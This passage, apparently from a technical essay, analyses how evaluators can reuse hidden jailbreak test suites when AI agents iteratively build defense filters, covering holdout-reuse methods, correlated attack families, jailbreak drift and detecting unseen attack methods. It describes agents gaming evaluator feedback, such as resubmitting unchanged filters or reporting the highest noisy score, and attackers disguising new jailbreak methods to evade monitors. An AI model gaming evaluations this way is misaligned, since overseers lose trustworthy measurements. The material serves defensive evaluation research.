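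The squared limit also depends on the test items being independent. Cohen and colleagues report that on correlated data, under natural conditions, the limit falls to about n even with noise. An attack suite with fifty rewordings of one prompt would be correlated in this way. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) studies how far accurate adaptive analysis remains possible on such data.

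The number of rounds matters as well as the number of queries. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) reviews bounds for queries that arrive in batches, with no feedback until a batch is complete. It also develops a way to limit the number of rounds by analyzing the analyst's program before it runs. An evaluator cannot analyze an AI agent this way but can release scores in batches, although the boosting attack still works if those scores are exact.

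### What the guarantees allow with 1,000 prompts

*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains that the number of times an evaluator can use a holdout grows roughly as the square of its size. This rule gives only the rate of growth. With 1,000 hidden prompts, the constants determine how many scores the holdout supports, so the rule alone doesn't show that it supports a million.

Suppose a defense-building agent makes ten submissions against a holdout of 1,000 prompts, and the evaluator wants a margin of error that holds for all ten answers with 95% confidence. With Gaussian noise, the formula from Rogers and colleagues gives a margin of about 34 points, even at the best noise level. Splitting the prompts into ten fresh sets of 100 gives 17 points, and returning exact scores while accounting for every filter the agent could have submitted gives 18. Adding noise therefore gives the weakest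 guarantee of the three at this size.

Thresholdout's theorem requires even more data. To answer 100 queries within ten points with 95% confidence, on a budget of one overfitted submission, it requires about 1.4 million holdout prompts. Testing each of the 100 submissions on its own fresh prompts would take about 41,500 in total. For very long searches, Thresholdout needs fewer prompts than fresh sets do. For a million queries with the same budget, the theorem requires 2.8 million prompts, while fresh sets would take 875 million. Few evaluators could write even 2.8 million attack prompts.

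These figures are proven limits, and the actual errors may be smaller. Rogers and colleagues tested this by simulating a hostile query strategy on 5,000 data points. With plain Gaussian noise, the strategy caused errors within a factor of 2.5 of the proven limit, even with 50,000 queries, so a better proof could not lower that limit much. With Thresholdout, the worst errors they could produce were far below the limit, so either the limit is much too high or nobody has found the best attack.

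Rogers and colleagues' own method, Guess and Check, is designed to do better when the analyst is not hostile. For each query, the analyst supplies an estimate and a margin, obtained in any way from separate data. The method uses the holdout only to check whether the estimate is within the margin. If the check fails, the method returns a corrected answer, but the margins it can confirm later are wider because the failure has revealed something about the holdout. With 1,000 holdout prompts, Hoeffding's inequality gives the tenth check a margin of about 7 points if the first nine passed. If one of them failed and the evaluator returned a score rounded to a whole percentage point, the margin is about 9. Both margins are much better than 34 points, but the analyst needs extra data for the estimates, and an agent whose estimates are usually wrong would soon lose the advantage.

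### Small gains and repeated submissions

Noise also makes development harder, because most improvements to a good filter are small. Suppose a new rule changes 20 decisions on the hidden prompts, correcting 16 and spoiling 4. The exact score rises by 1.2 points, and a worthless rule would do that well less than 1% of the time. If the evaluator adds Laplace noise with a scale of one point to each score, an agent that keeps the higher-scoring version would discard this improvement about 24% of the time.

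For a gain of 0.4 points, the noisy comparison is right about 60% of the time. The noise does less harm here, because even without it, a worthless rule that changes 20 decisions gains at least 0.4 points by chance a quarter of the time. Noise hides both lucky gains and real ones, so an agent that needs to see small real gains has to look for them on its own data, where it can test as often as it likes. It can then use the holdout for occasional checks.

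An agent might also try to remove the noise by submitting the same filter repeatedly. If each answer had fresh noise with a scale of one point, the average of 100 answers would typically be within 0.14 points of the exact score, a difference of one or two prompts. With more repetitions, the agent could recover exact scores and go back to the linear scan. It could also report the highest of the 100 answers, which would be about 4.5 points too high on average. The agents in Anthropic's August study resubmitted unchanged models for a similar reason.

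The evaluator can store each answer and return it again when the same filter is resubmitted. The agent then learns nothing new from an exact copy, but it can change one irrelevant decision and submit the result as a new filter. The dependable protection is to count every noisy answer, including repeats, against a total privacy budget and to stop answering when the budget runs out. Thresholdout does this for every answer it takes from the holdout. Like a cap on submissions, the budget has to cover everyone who shares results.

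## Reusing a holdout by reporting only improvements

An evaluator can also limit leakage by reporting nothing new about most submissions. An agent building a defense mainly needs to know which of its filters is the best so far and roughly how good it is. It has less need for an accurate score on each failed attempt. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* calls this the leaderboard principle. Blum and Hardt based a scoring method called the Ladder on this principle, in the same 2015 paper that described the boosting attack.

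### How the Ladder works

The evaluator chooses a step size, η, before the search begins, and then handles each submission as follows:

1. Calculate the filter's accuracy on the hidden prompts.
2. If the accuracy is more than η above the best score reported so far, round it to the nearest multiple of η and report it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, report the old best again.

The scores in this example are invented, with 1,000 hidden prompts and η = 2 points.

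| Submission | Accuracy on the holdout | Accuracy needed for a new report | Reported best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.3% | any | 88% |
| 2 | 89.9% | above 90% | 88% |
| 3 | 91.1% | above 90% | 92% |
| 4 | 93.4% | above 94% | 92% |
| 5 | 94.3% | above 94% | 94% |

The second filter is slightly better than the first, but the agent gets the same answer it would get if the filter had failed on every prompt. The fourth filter classifies 23 more prompts correctly than the third, but the agent doesn't learn this either, because rounding had already raised the reported best to 92%.

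Blum and Hardt judge the method by its leaderboard error. This is the largest gap, at any point in the search, between the reported best and the population score of the best filter submitted so far. It ignores errors about all the other filters, so the limit of roughly n² adaptive queries does not apply. For k submissions and n hidden prompts, they prove that the Ladder's leaderboard error is, with high probability, at most of the order of

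(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm. With exact scores, the boosting attack can produce an error that grows with √k.

### Counting transcripts instead of queries

The proof uses the same counting argument as the earlier margins for repeated submissions. Each transcript, or possible sequence of answers, leads to one filter the agent could submit next, so the margin depends on the number of transcripts and only indirectly on the number of submissions.

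The Ladder allows far fewer transcripts than exact scoring does, because the reported best can only rise, and each rise is at least η. With η set to 5 points, the best can rise at most 20 times, however many filters the agent submits. The rounds in which it rose and the new values fully determine the transcript.

For 100 submissions and a 5-point step, the Ladder allows about 10²³ possible filters, compared with about 10²⁹⁷ for exact scores. With 1,000 prompts, the Ladder's margin is 17 points, and the step adds up to 5 more, for a total of at most 22. The margin for exact scores is 59 points. With 10,000 submissions, the Ladder's total grows only to about 33 points, while the margin for exact scores exceeds 100 points and so guarantees nothing.

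The cube root in the error bound comes from the choice of step. A smaller step makes the reported scores more precise, but it also allows more rises and therefore more transcripts. With about 1/η possible rises, the sampling error is roughly √(log(kn)/(ηn)). Setting the step η equal to this sampling error makes both about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which is also the order of the total error. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even if all the submissions are fixed in advance.

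### Attacking the Ladder

The boosting attack needs scores for many random rules, but random rules soon stop setting records. Even with no minimum step, 100 of them set only about five records on average, which leaves the attacker few scores to use in the final majority vote. In a simulation with 4,000 hidden labels, Blum and Hardt found that the attack strongly inflated ordinary Kaggle scores, while the Ladder's error was no larger than they would expect from choosing the best of many random submissions.

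That simulation used a version of the Ladder that calculates its step from the submissions. It reports a new best only if the gain exceeds s/√n, where n is the number of holdout items and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between two submissions. For two filters that disagree on 40 of 1,000 prompts, the gain must exceed about 0.6 points. Blum and Hardt call this test a heuristic because it assumes that the submissions do not depend on the holdout. When they applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, only a few places in the top ten changed, and the differences between the entries involved were not statistically significant.

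An agent can keep getting scores if it already knows the right decisions on some easy prompts. It starts with a filter that deliberately gets these prompts wrong, then corrects a few of them each time it tries a new random rule, so almost every submission sets a record and receives a score. The agent can then subtract the gain from the easy prompts to find how well the random rule did on the rest. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) uses this idea to prove that no method whose released scores stay close to the exact ones can improve on an error of order n^(−1/3).

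Hardt's solution, the Shaky Ladder, adds noise to both the comparison and the released score, which lowers the error to about n^(−2/5). In simulations of a majority-vote attack, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n removed most of the attack's effect. With 1,000 prompts, that standard deviation is 9.5 percentage points, so a filter that got 93% right could easily receive a score of 85%.

### One bit per submission

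Martin Bertran, Aaron Roth and Steven Wu removed the score altogether in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (June 2026). After each submission, the agent learns only whether the new model beat the best one so far. An improvement of a single test item counts. The evaluator sets limits in advance on the number of submissions (T) and improvements (K), and the search ends when it reaches either one.

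A transcript is now just a list of the rounds that brought an improvement. The first submission always counts as one, so the number of possible transcripts up to the jth improvement is the number of ways to choose j − 1 rounds from the remaining T − 1. If N is that number, the margin at the jth improvement is

√( ln(2NK/0.05) / 2n )

where 0.05 is the total error level, shared equally among the K improvements. For 50 submissions and seven improvements, N is 49 choose 6, or about 14 million, and the logarithm is 22.1. The margin at the seventh improvement is then 4.7 points with 5,000 test items and 10.5 points with 1,000. With 50 exact scores on 1,000 items, it would be 41 points.

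A formula that is tighter for accuracies far from 50% gives a narrower range for a good filter. If the filter in the running example scores 93% on its 1,000 prompts at the seventh improvement, its population score is between about 86.4% and 97.1%. These guarantees hold only if the evaluator fixes both limits before the search, because choosing them afterwards to fit the transcript would invalidate the union bound.

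Bertran and colleagues tested one-bit feedback on eight datasets, using agents running on Claude Opus. The datasets covered census records, simulated gene activity, movie reviews, two image recognition tasks, image generation, language modeling and reward modeling (predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer). The researchers ran each task three times with full scores and three times with one-bit feedback, then measured the results on data that neither group of agents had received feedback on. On all eight datasets, the one-bit agents did as well as the others or slightly better.

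On the five classification tasks, scores on the reused data differed from scores on fresh data by at most 1.9 points. The tighter formula gave guaranteed margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and every difference was within its margin.

Bertran and colleagues think a single bit was enough because the agents were mostly choosing between very different strategies, whose effects were large. But an agent refining an already good filter may be looking for gains of half a point. The test for every task also had at least 5,000 items, and a single bit from a test with a few hundred items would often reflect luck.

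### Rebuilding a result from a short prompt

Bertran and colleagues also looked for overfitting in agents that had seen full scores. Whenever one of these agents reached a new best score, another language model summarized its strategy in at most 32 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result using only that summary and the training data. If the original gain had depended on quirks of the test items, the summary would have been too short to describe many of them.

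The fresh agents came within 5% of the original result at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Without a summary, they only reached the level of the original agent's first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information. In one language modeling run with about 30 design choices, the summary still worked at 16 tokens but failed at eight, when it no longer mentioned choices such as the batch size.

The researchers then deliberately caused overfitting to see whether the test could detect it. They gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. For some tasks they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. Fresh agents with 128-token summaries could not reproduce any of these 38 results. They also failed at 6 of the other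 64 checkpoints, a false alarm rate of 9%.

This is good evidence that the test catches crude overfitting, since many of these agents trained on the validation examples. It is weaker evidence about an agent that gains two points by keeping lucky changes, because a shortfall that small would count as a successful reproduction. The formal guarantee is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 test items, the margin for a 32-token summary is about 20 points, because the proof treats every string of tokens as equally likely. The guarantee also applies to the rebuilt model, not the original.

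Both methods assume that the short message is the agent's only source of information about the test. A language model that memorized test items during training has another source, which counting the bits in the message cannot limit.

### Certifying every improvement

With one-bit feedback, an agent can mistake luck for progress. The worthless rule that reverses 20 decisions at random scores higher about 41% of the time. An agent that submitted only such changes would use up its seven improvements after about 15 further submissions. The margin for its final score would still hold, but none of the reported improvements would be real.

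*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called REUSE to prevent this. In each round, the agent proposes K candidates, and the evaluator compares each one with the current system on the same hidden items. The agent learns only which candidate, if any, the evaluator promoted to replace the current system. With probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the search improves the population score.

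The comparison uses only the items on which the two systems differ. If the candidate were no better, it would win each of these with a probability of at most one half. The evaluator calculates how likely the candidate's number of wins would be if each item were decided by a fair coin toss, and promotes the candidate only if this probability is small enough.

How small depends on the round, t, and the number of earlier promotions, p. Sun and colleagues divide the total error level α over every decision history that could have occurred. There are C(t − 1, p) ways to choose the rounds in which the promotions took place, and each promotion could have gone to any of K candidates. The error budget for one comparison is

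δ = α · w · v / ( C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1) )

where w = 1/(t(t + 1)) and v = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)). The extra factor of K covers the candidates in the current round. The weights w and v each sum to one over all possible values, so the budgets for all histories add up to no more than α, even in an endless search.

Part of δ pays for the promotion test, and the rest pays for a lower limit on the size of the gain. The evaluator adds up these lower limits to certify the total progress since the start, but doesn't show the total to the agent during the search. With an equal split, the smallest true gain that the test can reliably detect is about

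√(2dL/n), where L = ln(2/δ)

and d is the share of items on which the two systems differ.

Suppose an evaluator with 1,000 hidden prompts tests one candidate per round at an error level of 5%. By round 50, five candidates have been promoted, and the next one differs from the current filter on 20% of the prompts. There are about 1.9 million ways to place five promotions in 49 rounds, so δ is about 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ and L is 29.7. The candidate needs a true gain of about 11 points. It would be promoted if it won 155 of the 200 disputed prompts, whereas a single test fixed in advance would require only 113. Allowing for every possible promotion history accounts for about 3 of the 11 points, and the repeated testing accounts for most of the rest.

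Small revisions are less likely to pass the test. At this stage of the search, a candidate that introduces no new mistakes needs at least 43 corrections, because 42 in a row are still slightly too likely to occur by chance. A filter with 93% accuracy makes only 70 mistakes on the 1,000 prompts, so the agent would have to fix most of them in one revision. In the first round, eight corrections without a new mistake would have been enough.

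Sun and colleagues show that, for a broad class of promotion rules, an agent can eventually force a false promotion unless the threshold rises at a rate comparable to the one in their formula.

### The REUSE experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on the task of predicting forest cover type from map data. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed up to eight changes to a classification program. The same hidden test set decided every promotion, and 20,000 separate development examples helped guide the proposals. The researchers then used 50,000 further examples to check whether each promoted change was a real improvement. They ran every method 30 times. These are results with a test set of 2,000 items:

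| Promotion rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Final true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best-scoring candidate | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Population-based search | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 points |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Error budget split evenly over all comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

The population-based search had the highest share of false promotions, 20.7%. REUSE made no false promotions in this setting or with 10,000 test items. With 10,000 items, it made 5.9 promotions per run and gained 7.19 points.

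Keeping the best-scoring candidate led to the same final gain as REUSE, so the false promotions did little damage to the final system. The advantage of REUSE is a reliable record of which changes helped, which an evaluator would want before copying a change into other defenses.

REUSE made more promotions than the evenly split budget, even though its tests were stricter for most of the 200 rounds. The error formula therefore can't explain why REUSE gained so much more, and the way each method chose its candidates may have mattered. The task also suited REUSE, because seven points of possible improvement left room for a few large steps.

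### Many ways to be the best

The Ladder protects a holdout because few submissions can clearly beat the previous best score in a single ranking. Jailbreak filters can be ranked in several ways, since one user may care most about role-play attacks and another about false refusals. Allouah and Duchi studied what happens when users can combine several criteria with any weights.

Consider three filters scored on two attack families. The first blocks 90% of role-play attacks and 10% of odd-character attacks, the second blocks 60% of each, and the third blocks 10% of role-play attacks and 90% of odd-character attacks. Each is the best under some weighting of the two families. A ladder based only on role-play scores would discard the third filter, although it is the best choice for users worried about odd-character attacks. To serve all users, the evaluator has to release information about all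 three.

Allouah and Duchi prove that the number of filters that can take the lead in this way, each by a fixed margin, can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. Once the number of criteria reaches a large enough multiple of log k, each of the k submissions can take the lead under some weighting. This explains why the necessary test size goes from growing with log k to growing with √k as criteria are added. If k rises from a thousand to a million, log k doubles, while √k grows about 32-fold.

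They showed the effect on real benchmarks by attacking with random routers, which send each prompt to one of two language models. In one version, the evaluator reported a router's task scores unless an earlier submission had been at least as good on every task and better on one. In the other, it reported only new records in the overall score. A false winner ranked first on the reused items but not on fresh ones.

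| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | False winners, task scores | False winners, overall records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 100% | 61.2% |

On HELM Lite, the largest of the four tests, the attack almost always failed when the evaluator reported only overall records, but almost always succeeded when the evaluator released task scores. The results for overall records show that reporting only improvements gives limited protection if any improvement counts, however small. When Allouah and Duchi required a margin of half a point on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell from 56.0% to 8.4% for overall records, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% for task scores. Larger margins lowered the rates further, but they can hide real improvements.

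### Scores for each attack family

An evaluator who reports accuracy on benign prompts and on each of ten attack families uses 11 criteria. The agent can combine those numbers with any weights, even if the evaluator never publishes a weighted ranking. Agents in Anthropic's August study received a separate score for each named benchmark, which is the same kind of feedback with fewer criteria.

The evaluator can avoid most of the problem by choosing one set of weights in advance and reporting only the combined score. This produces a single ranking, however many families there are. The evaluator can still calculate the family scores and publish them after the search.

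Comparing filters on one family at a time is riskier than using a single ranking but much safer than allowing every weighting. With a margin of 5 points, a single ranking can have at most 21 successive leaders, counting the first submission, and eleven separate rankings can have at most 221 in total. But in a family of only 50 prompts, a 5-point margin is just two or three prompts, so it means little. Raising the margin to 20 points would require a gain of more than ten prompts and reduce the maximum from 221 to 56.

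Allouah and Duchi also propose a Frontier Ladder for evaluators who must support many weightings of the criteria. It releases a submission's scores only if they beat the previous best by a margin under at least one weighting, and it adds noise to both the comparison and the scores. The test it needs can still grow exponentially with the number of criteria, until treating every submission as an ordinary adaptive query would require a smaller test.

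### What each kind of feedback hides

The table compares five ways to respond to an agent that submits filters to be scored on 1,000 hidden prompts. The margin is the largest gap, at 95% confidence, between the final filter's accuracy on those prompts and its population score. It is calculated for 50 submissions in every row except the last.

| Feedback | What the agent learns | What it can no longer detect | Margin |
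|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | How many prompts each filter got right | Nothing about overall accuracy | 41 points |
| Scores rounded to the nearest 5 points | Roughly how good each filter is | Most small changes | 28 points |
| Ladder with a 5-point step | Roughly how good the best filter is | Small gains, and how badly a filter failed | 15 points |
| One bit, at most seven improvements | Whether each filter beat the best so far | The size of any gain or loss | 10.5 points |
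| Exact scores, ten submissions only | How many prompts each of the ten got right | Anything about later filters | 18 points |

The Ladder gives a much better guarantee than rounding every score to the same precision, because it reports a new score only when a filter beats the previous best.

A cap on submissions limits how many answers the agent gets but leaves each one fully informative. It suits an agent that can do most of its testing elsewhere. In Anthropic's April study, caps made little difference until they were as low as about ten submissions.

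All five margins concern the value of the final score, while REUSE tests whether each accepted change was an improvement. An evaluator who wants both guarantees has to divide the error level between them.

### Does one-bit feedback starve research?

An agent learns more from an explanation of its mistakes than from a pass or fail result alone. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models solve a task within a fixed number of attempts when they receive feedback after each failure. On a benchmark of reasoning in specialist fields, no model solved more than about 14% of the tasks through independent attempts. With feedback, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% within five attempts. The value of detailed feedback depended on the benchmark and the model.

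An evaluator can't give such feedback about hidden attacks without disclosing them, but the agent can get it from attacks outside the holdout, including ones it writes itself. In the successful experiments with restricted feedback, the agents likewise had data outside the holdout to learn from. Bertran and colleagues' agents had large training sets, and Sun and colleagues' agents had 20,000 development examples. Neither study shows that an agent could do good research from yes-or-no answers alone.

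Restricted feedback hides small gains, such as four prompts in 1,000, but these are often luck anyway. Hiding moderate gains is a greater loss. At round 50, REUSE would reject even the revision in the earlier example, which corrects 16 decisions and spoils four.

The agent can partly make up for this by submitting less often and combining its improvements. In the worked example, ten revisions that each correct five decisions and spoil none would all fail if the agent submitted them one at a time. Together they correct 50, more than the 43 needed for promotion. The agent would have to use its own attacks to decide which revisions to combine.

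The objection is strongest when the agent's own attacks differ from the hidden ones. The filter may then do very well on the agent's tests while missing an entire hidden family, and the agent cannot locate the gap from a single overall bit. An evaluator could allow a small amount of leakage to address this. If the agent's only feedback is a pass or fail for each of ten families, given twice during the search, it receives 20 bits, and the margin for the final filter's overall accuracy is 9.4 points. The agent could use these results to find the families where its filter is weakest, but they would guarantee very little about accuracy on any one family, since the margin for a family of 50 prompts would be 42 points.

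## Whether the guarantees hold for attack suites

The theorems about reusable holdouts assume that an evaluator draws the test items independently from one fixed source and wants to estimate an average. Attack suites rarely meet these assumptions. Evaluators collect many prompts that use a few known methods, attackers invent new methods after the test, and a single successful attack may matter more than the average. Thresholdout, which consults the holdout only to check the agent's own estimate, also works less well when the hidden attacks differ from the ones the agent has.

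### Many attacks, few families

Suppose a jailbreak filter blocks half of the 500 hidden attacks in the running example. If the results were independent, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured rate and the population rate) would be √(0.25/500), or 2.2 percentage points. But the attacks come from ten families of 50, and a filter that blocks one role-play attack will probably block others. If the results for two attacks from the same family have a correlation of 0.5, a filter that blocks one has a 75% chance of blocking the other, instead of 50%.

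The effective sample size is the number of independent attacks that would give an equally precise result. For n attacks in families of m, with correlation ρ within each family, it is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The effective size is 500/25.5, or about 20 attacks, so the standard error is about 11 points rather than the 2 points expected from 500 independent attacks. Adding more attacks to the same families barely helps. With 500 in each family, or 5,000 in total, the effective size is still about 20. If the evaluator instead spreads the original 500 attacks over 100 families of five, the effective size rises to 167 and the standard error falls to 3.9 points.

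The effective size falls to 20 when the evaluator treats the ten families as a sample and wants to know how well the filter would block attack families in general, which is usually the more important question about a hidden suite. If the evaluator only wants to know how well the filter blocks these ten families, and each attack is an independent draw from its family, the ordinary margins of error still hold.

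Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which translates 250 math questions into several languages, it was almost twice the ordinary one. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, notes that researchers still mostly report scores without error bars. Safety tests can have many near-copies too. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses 7,725 queries, made up of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals.

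### Adding noise when attacks are correlated

Correlation between holdout items also weakens the protection that noisy scores give against an agent that adapts to them. In *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations*, Kontorovich, Sadigurschi and Stemmer (2022) measure dependence from 0 to 1 by how much knowing every other item in the holdout changes the probabilities for the remaining one. If the dependence is ψ, the error of a differentially private mechanism grows by at most 2ψ. They also give an example in which the extra error is of order ψ, so a better proof could not remove it.

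A dependence of 0.01 would weaken the guarantee by only two points. Kontorovich and colleagues do not discuss attack suites, but their measure of dependence, ψ, is easy to apply to them. Suppose an evaluator picks ten families at random from 1,000 and writes 50 attacks in each. Anyone who sees 49 attacks from a family knows which family the fiftieth belongs to, so ψ is close to 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

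The proof in *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* uses a holdout that closely resembles an attack suite, with a few distinct elements each repeated many times. The analyst aims every query at one group of possible elements, and the noisy answers gradually reveal which member of the group is in the holdout. With ten distinct elements, noise of any size fails after on the order of a hundred queries, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. Adding more copies does not raise that number. Attacks in a real family are not exact copies, so a real suite would probably withstand more queries.

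Zhao (2019), in *Adaptive Statistical Learning with Bayesian Differential Privacy*, shows that a holdout of correlated items is reusable if the noise satisfies a stricter kind of privacy that accounts for the correlations. An attack suite could need much more noise to meet this standard. Swapping one of 500 attacks changes the block rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, but swapping a whole family of 50 can change it by 10, so hiding the family takes 50 times as much noise.

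Guarantees based on limiting the amount of feedback apply better to attack suites. Dwork and colleagues show that k bits of feedback multiply the chance of a misleading result by at most 2^k, however the items were drawn. But that chance is much larger to begin with when there are few independent units. For example, one-bit feedback with 50 submissions and at most seven improvements gives a margin of 10.5 points on 1,000 independent prompts. With 100 families, each treated as a single unit, the margin is 33 points.

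### Attacks that appear after the test

A population score describes performance on further attacks from the same source as the holdout, but attackers' sources change over time. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects a jailbreak detector in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from ten months of 2023, trained a detector on the first month, and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. An evaluator with a holdout from the first month could have measured the 0.2% very precisely without learning anything about the later increase.

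The exact rates are uncertain because the data are partly simulated. Piet and colleagues drew 3,000 of the jailbreaks from 76 exploits on a website, choosing popular and trending ones more often, and paired each jailbreak with a different harmful request. If prompts that share an exploit had a correlation of 0.5, those 3,000 would provide no more information than about 150 independent attacks.

The drift was gradual enough that retraining the detector every week on its own labels kept it accurate. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the fixed one caught 95.8%. But retraining did not prepare it for a sudden change. When the researchers tested it on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attack methods absent from the data, it caught only 14% and 10% of the attacks that produced harmful answers. A second detector, which replaces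 the harmful request in a suspicious prompt with ten others and checks whether the model answers those too, caught 79% and 51%.

Piet and colleagues assumed that these attackers did not know about the detector or did not adapt to it. Tests of PIGuard and MELON showed that an attacker who studies a defense can do far more damage. No reusable-holdout theorem limits that damage, because the attacker chooses attacks after seeing the filter instead of drawing them from the evaluator's source.

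An evaluator could keep a suite current by adding new attacks as they appear. Marchant and Rubinstein (2024), in *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data*, proved the first guarantees for a holdout that grows while an analyst is using it. They require new items to come from the same distribution as the old ones and leave changing distributions to future work. A suite that gains a new jailbreak method each month would change in distribution as it grows, so these guarantees would not cover it.

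### Noticing an unseen attack method

An evaluator who cannot predict new attacks may still be able to notice them. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that monitors a stream of attack prompts and checks whether any known attack method could have produced them.

Their detector, Persist-3, uses the target model's internal representation of each prompt. For every known method, it calculates the share of that method's past prompts that were at least as unusual as the new one. It averages this evidence over the last ten prompts and picks the known method that fits best. If even the best fit is poor three times in a row, it raises an alarm.

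Qian and colleagues held out each of eleven attack methods in turn. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of switches to the unseen method, and another detector that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm on any of 1,835 streams that came from a single known method. In a replay of recorded attacks, adding either detector to an existing filter stopped 7 to 10 percentage points more of the attacks that had originally succeeded, assuming that flagging a prompt prevents the harmful answer.

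An evaluator could also treat such an alarm as a sign that a filter's old score no longer applies to the attacks it faces. Qian and colleagues do not propose this use, and their results suggest a limit to it. The methods that most resembled a known one were the hardest to detect, and the correlation between distance from the nearest known method and detection rate was 0.98. An attacker who disguised a new method as an old one could therefore avoid the alarm, and the filter might still fail to block the attack.

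### The worst attack instead of the average

A filter that blocks 99.8% of attacks might be good enough for mild abuse but not for requests about chemical weapons. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that even one failure can be catastrophic when the stakes are high. They study the worst-query risk, the highest probability of a harmful answer among all the queries a model receives.

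A small holdout can easily miss the worst query. If one query in 10,000 is dangerous, 500 independent queries have about a 5% chance of including one, while 10,000 queries have a 63% chance. Jones and colleagues address this by estimating the probability that each query in a small sample produces a harmful answer, fitting a line through the ten highest values on a transformed scale, and extending it to much larger numbers of queries. When they used at most 1,000 queries to predict the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, their estimates were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time. The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution, so it does not cover an attacker who adapts.

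Noise cannot easily protect a worst-case score, because the score can depend on one attack. Suppose 499 hidden attacks each work 1% of the time and one works 90% of the time. The worst-case score is 90%. Replacing that one attack could lower it to 1%, but the average would change by less than 0.2 points. *Individual Differential Privacy* (2016) notes that noise for a maximum must be large enough to cover the whole range of possible values, which here is 0 to 100. With the privacy parameter ε at 0.1, the noise scale is 2 points for an average over 500 attacks and 1,000 points for the maximum.

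The success rate for the worst family is less sensitive. In a family of 50, replacing one attack changes the rate by at most 2 points, so the noise scale at the same ε is 20 points, which is still too much to be useful. Even without added noise, the highest of ten measured rates tends to be too high. If every family has a true success rate of 10%, the highest measured rate will be about 17% on average. This error makes the filter look weaker than it is and can lead an agent to try to fix a weakness that does not exist.

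An evaluator can avoid the noise by answering only yes or no. Dwork and colleagues describe a second mechanism, SparseValidate, that answers any yes-or-no question about the holdout, including questions about a maximum. It limits the total number of questions and the number of times it can give one of the two answers. Their counting argument applies to a test in which a filter passes only if it blocks all 500 attacks.

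If the search ends at the first pass, the agent's only feedback before then is "fail", which it could have planned for, so its filters are effectively fixed in advance. If the attacks are independent draws, a single filter with a true attack success rate above 0.6% has less than a 5% chance of passing. With 20 submissions, the threshold rises only to 1.2%. The drawback is that the agent can't tell whether it is getting closer. The result is also much weaker if the ten families, rather than the individual attacks, are treated as the independent draws. A filter that blocks every attack from ten randomly chosen families could still fail against a quarter of all families.

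### Hidden attacks that are different by design

Dwork and colleagues' theorem for Thresholdout holds even if the hidden attacks look nothing like the agent's own, but every large gap between the agent's score and the holdout score uses up some of the budget. Large gaps are likely when an evaluator deliberately chooses unfamiliar attacks.

The invented numbers below show four submissions, with a threshold of 4 points, a budget of two, and no noise.

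| Submission | Known attacks blocked | Hidden attacks blocked | Gap | Corrected estimate | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 65% | 25 points | none yet | 25 points |
| 2 | 93% | 69% | 24 points | 68% | 1 point |
| 3 | 95% | 70% | 25 points | 70% | 0 points |
| 4 | 97% | 63% | 34 points | 72% | 9 points |

If the agent submits its score on known attacks each time, the first two submissions use up the budget and the third gets no answer. Neither submission shows that the agent has overfitted, since the gap between its scores on known and hidden attacks exists because the hidden attacks are harder.

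The agent can do better by using the first answer to correct its later estimates. It subtracts 25 points from each later score and submits the result as its estimate, which the theorem permits. The second and third submissions then pass the check without using any of the budget. The fourth uses the rest, but this time the answer is useful because it shows that the filter has improved on known attacks while getting worse on hidden ones. This correction is inferred from the theorem, and Dwork and colleagues did not test it. It works only while gains on known attacks carry over to hidden ones at a steady rate.

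Without the correction, the evaluator needs a budget as large as the number of submissions. The theorem then requires about 138 million hidden prompts to answer 100 queries within ten points, compared with 1.4 million for a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues also describe a one-sided version that uses up budget only when the agent's score is too high. That version would not help here, because harder hidden attacks make the agent's score too high every time.

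### Changing what the evaluator samples

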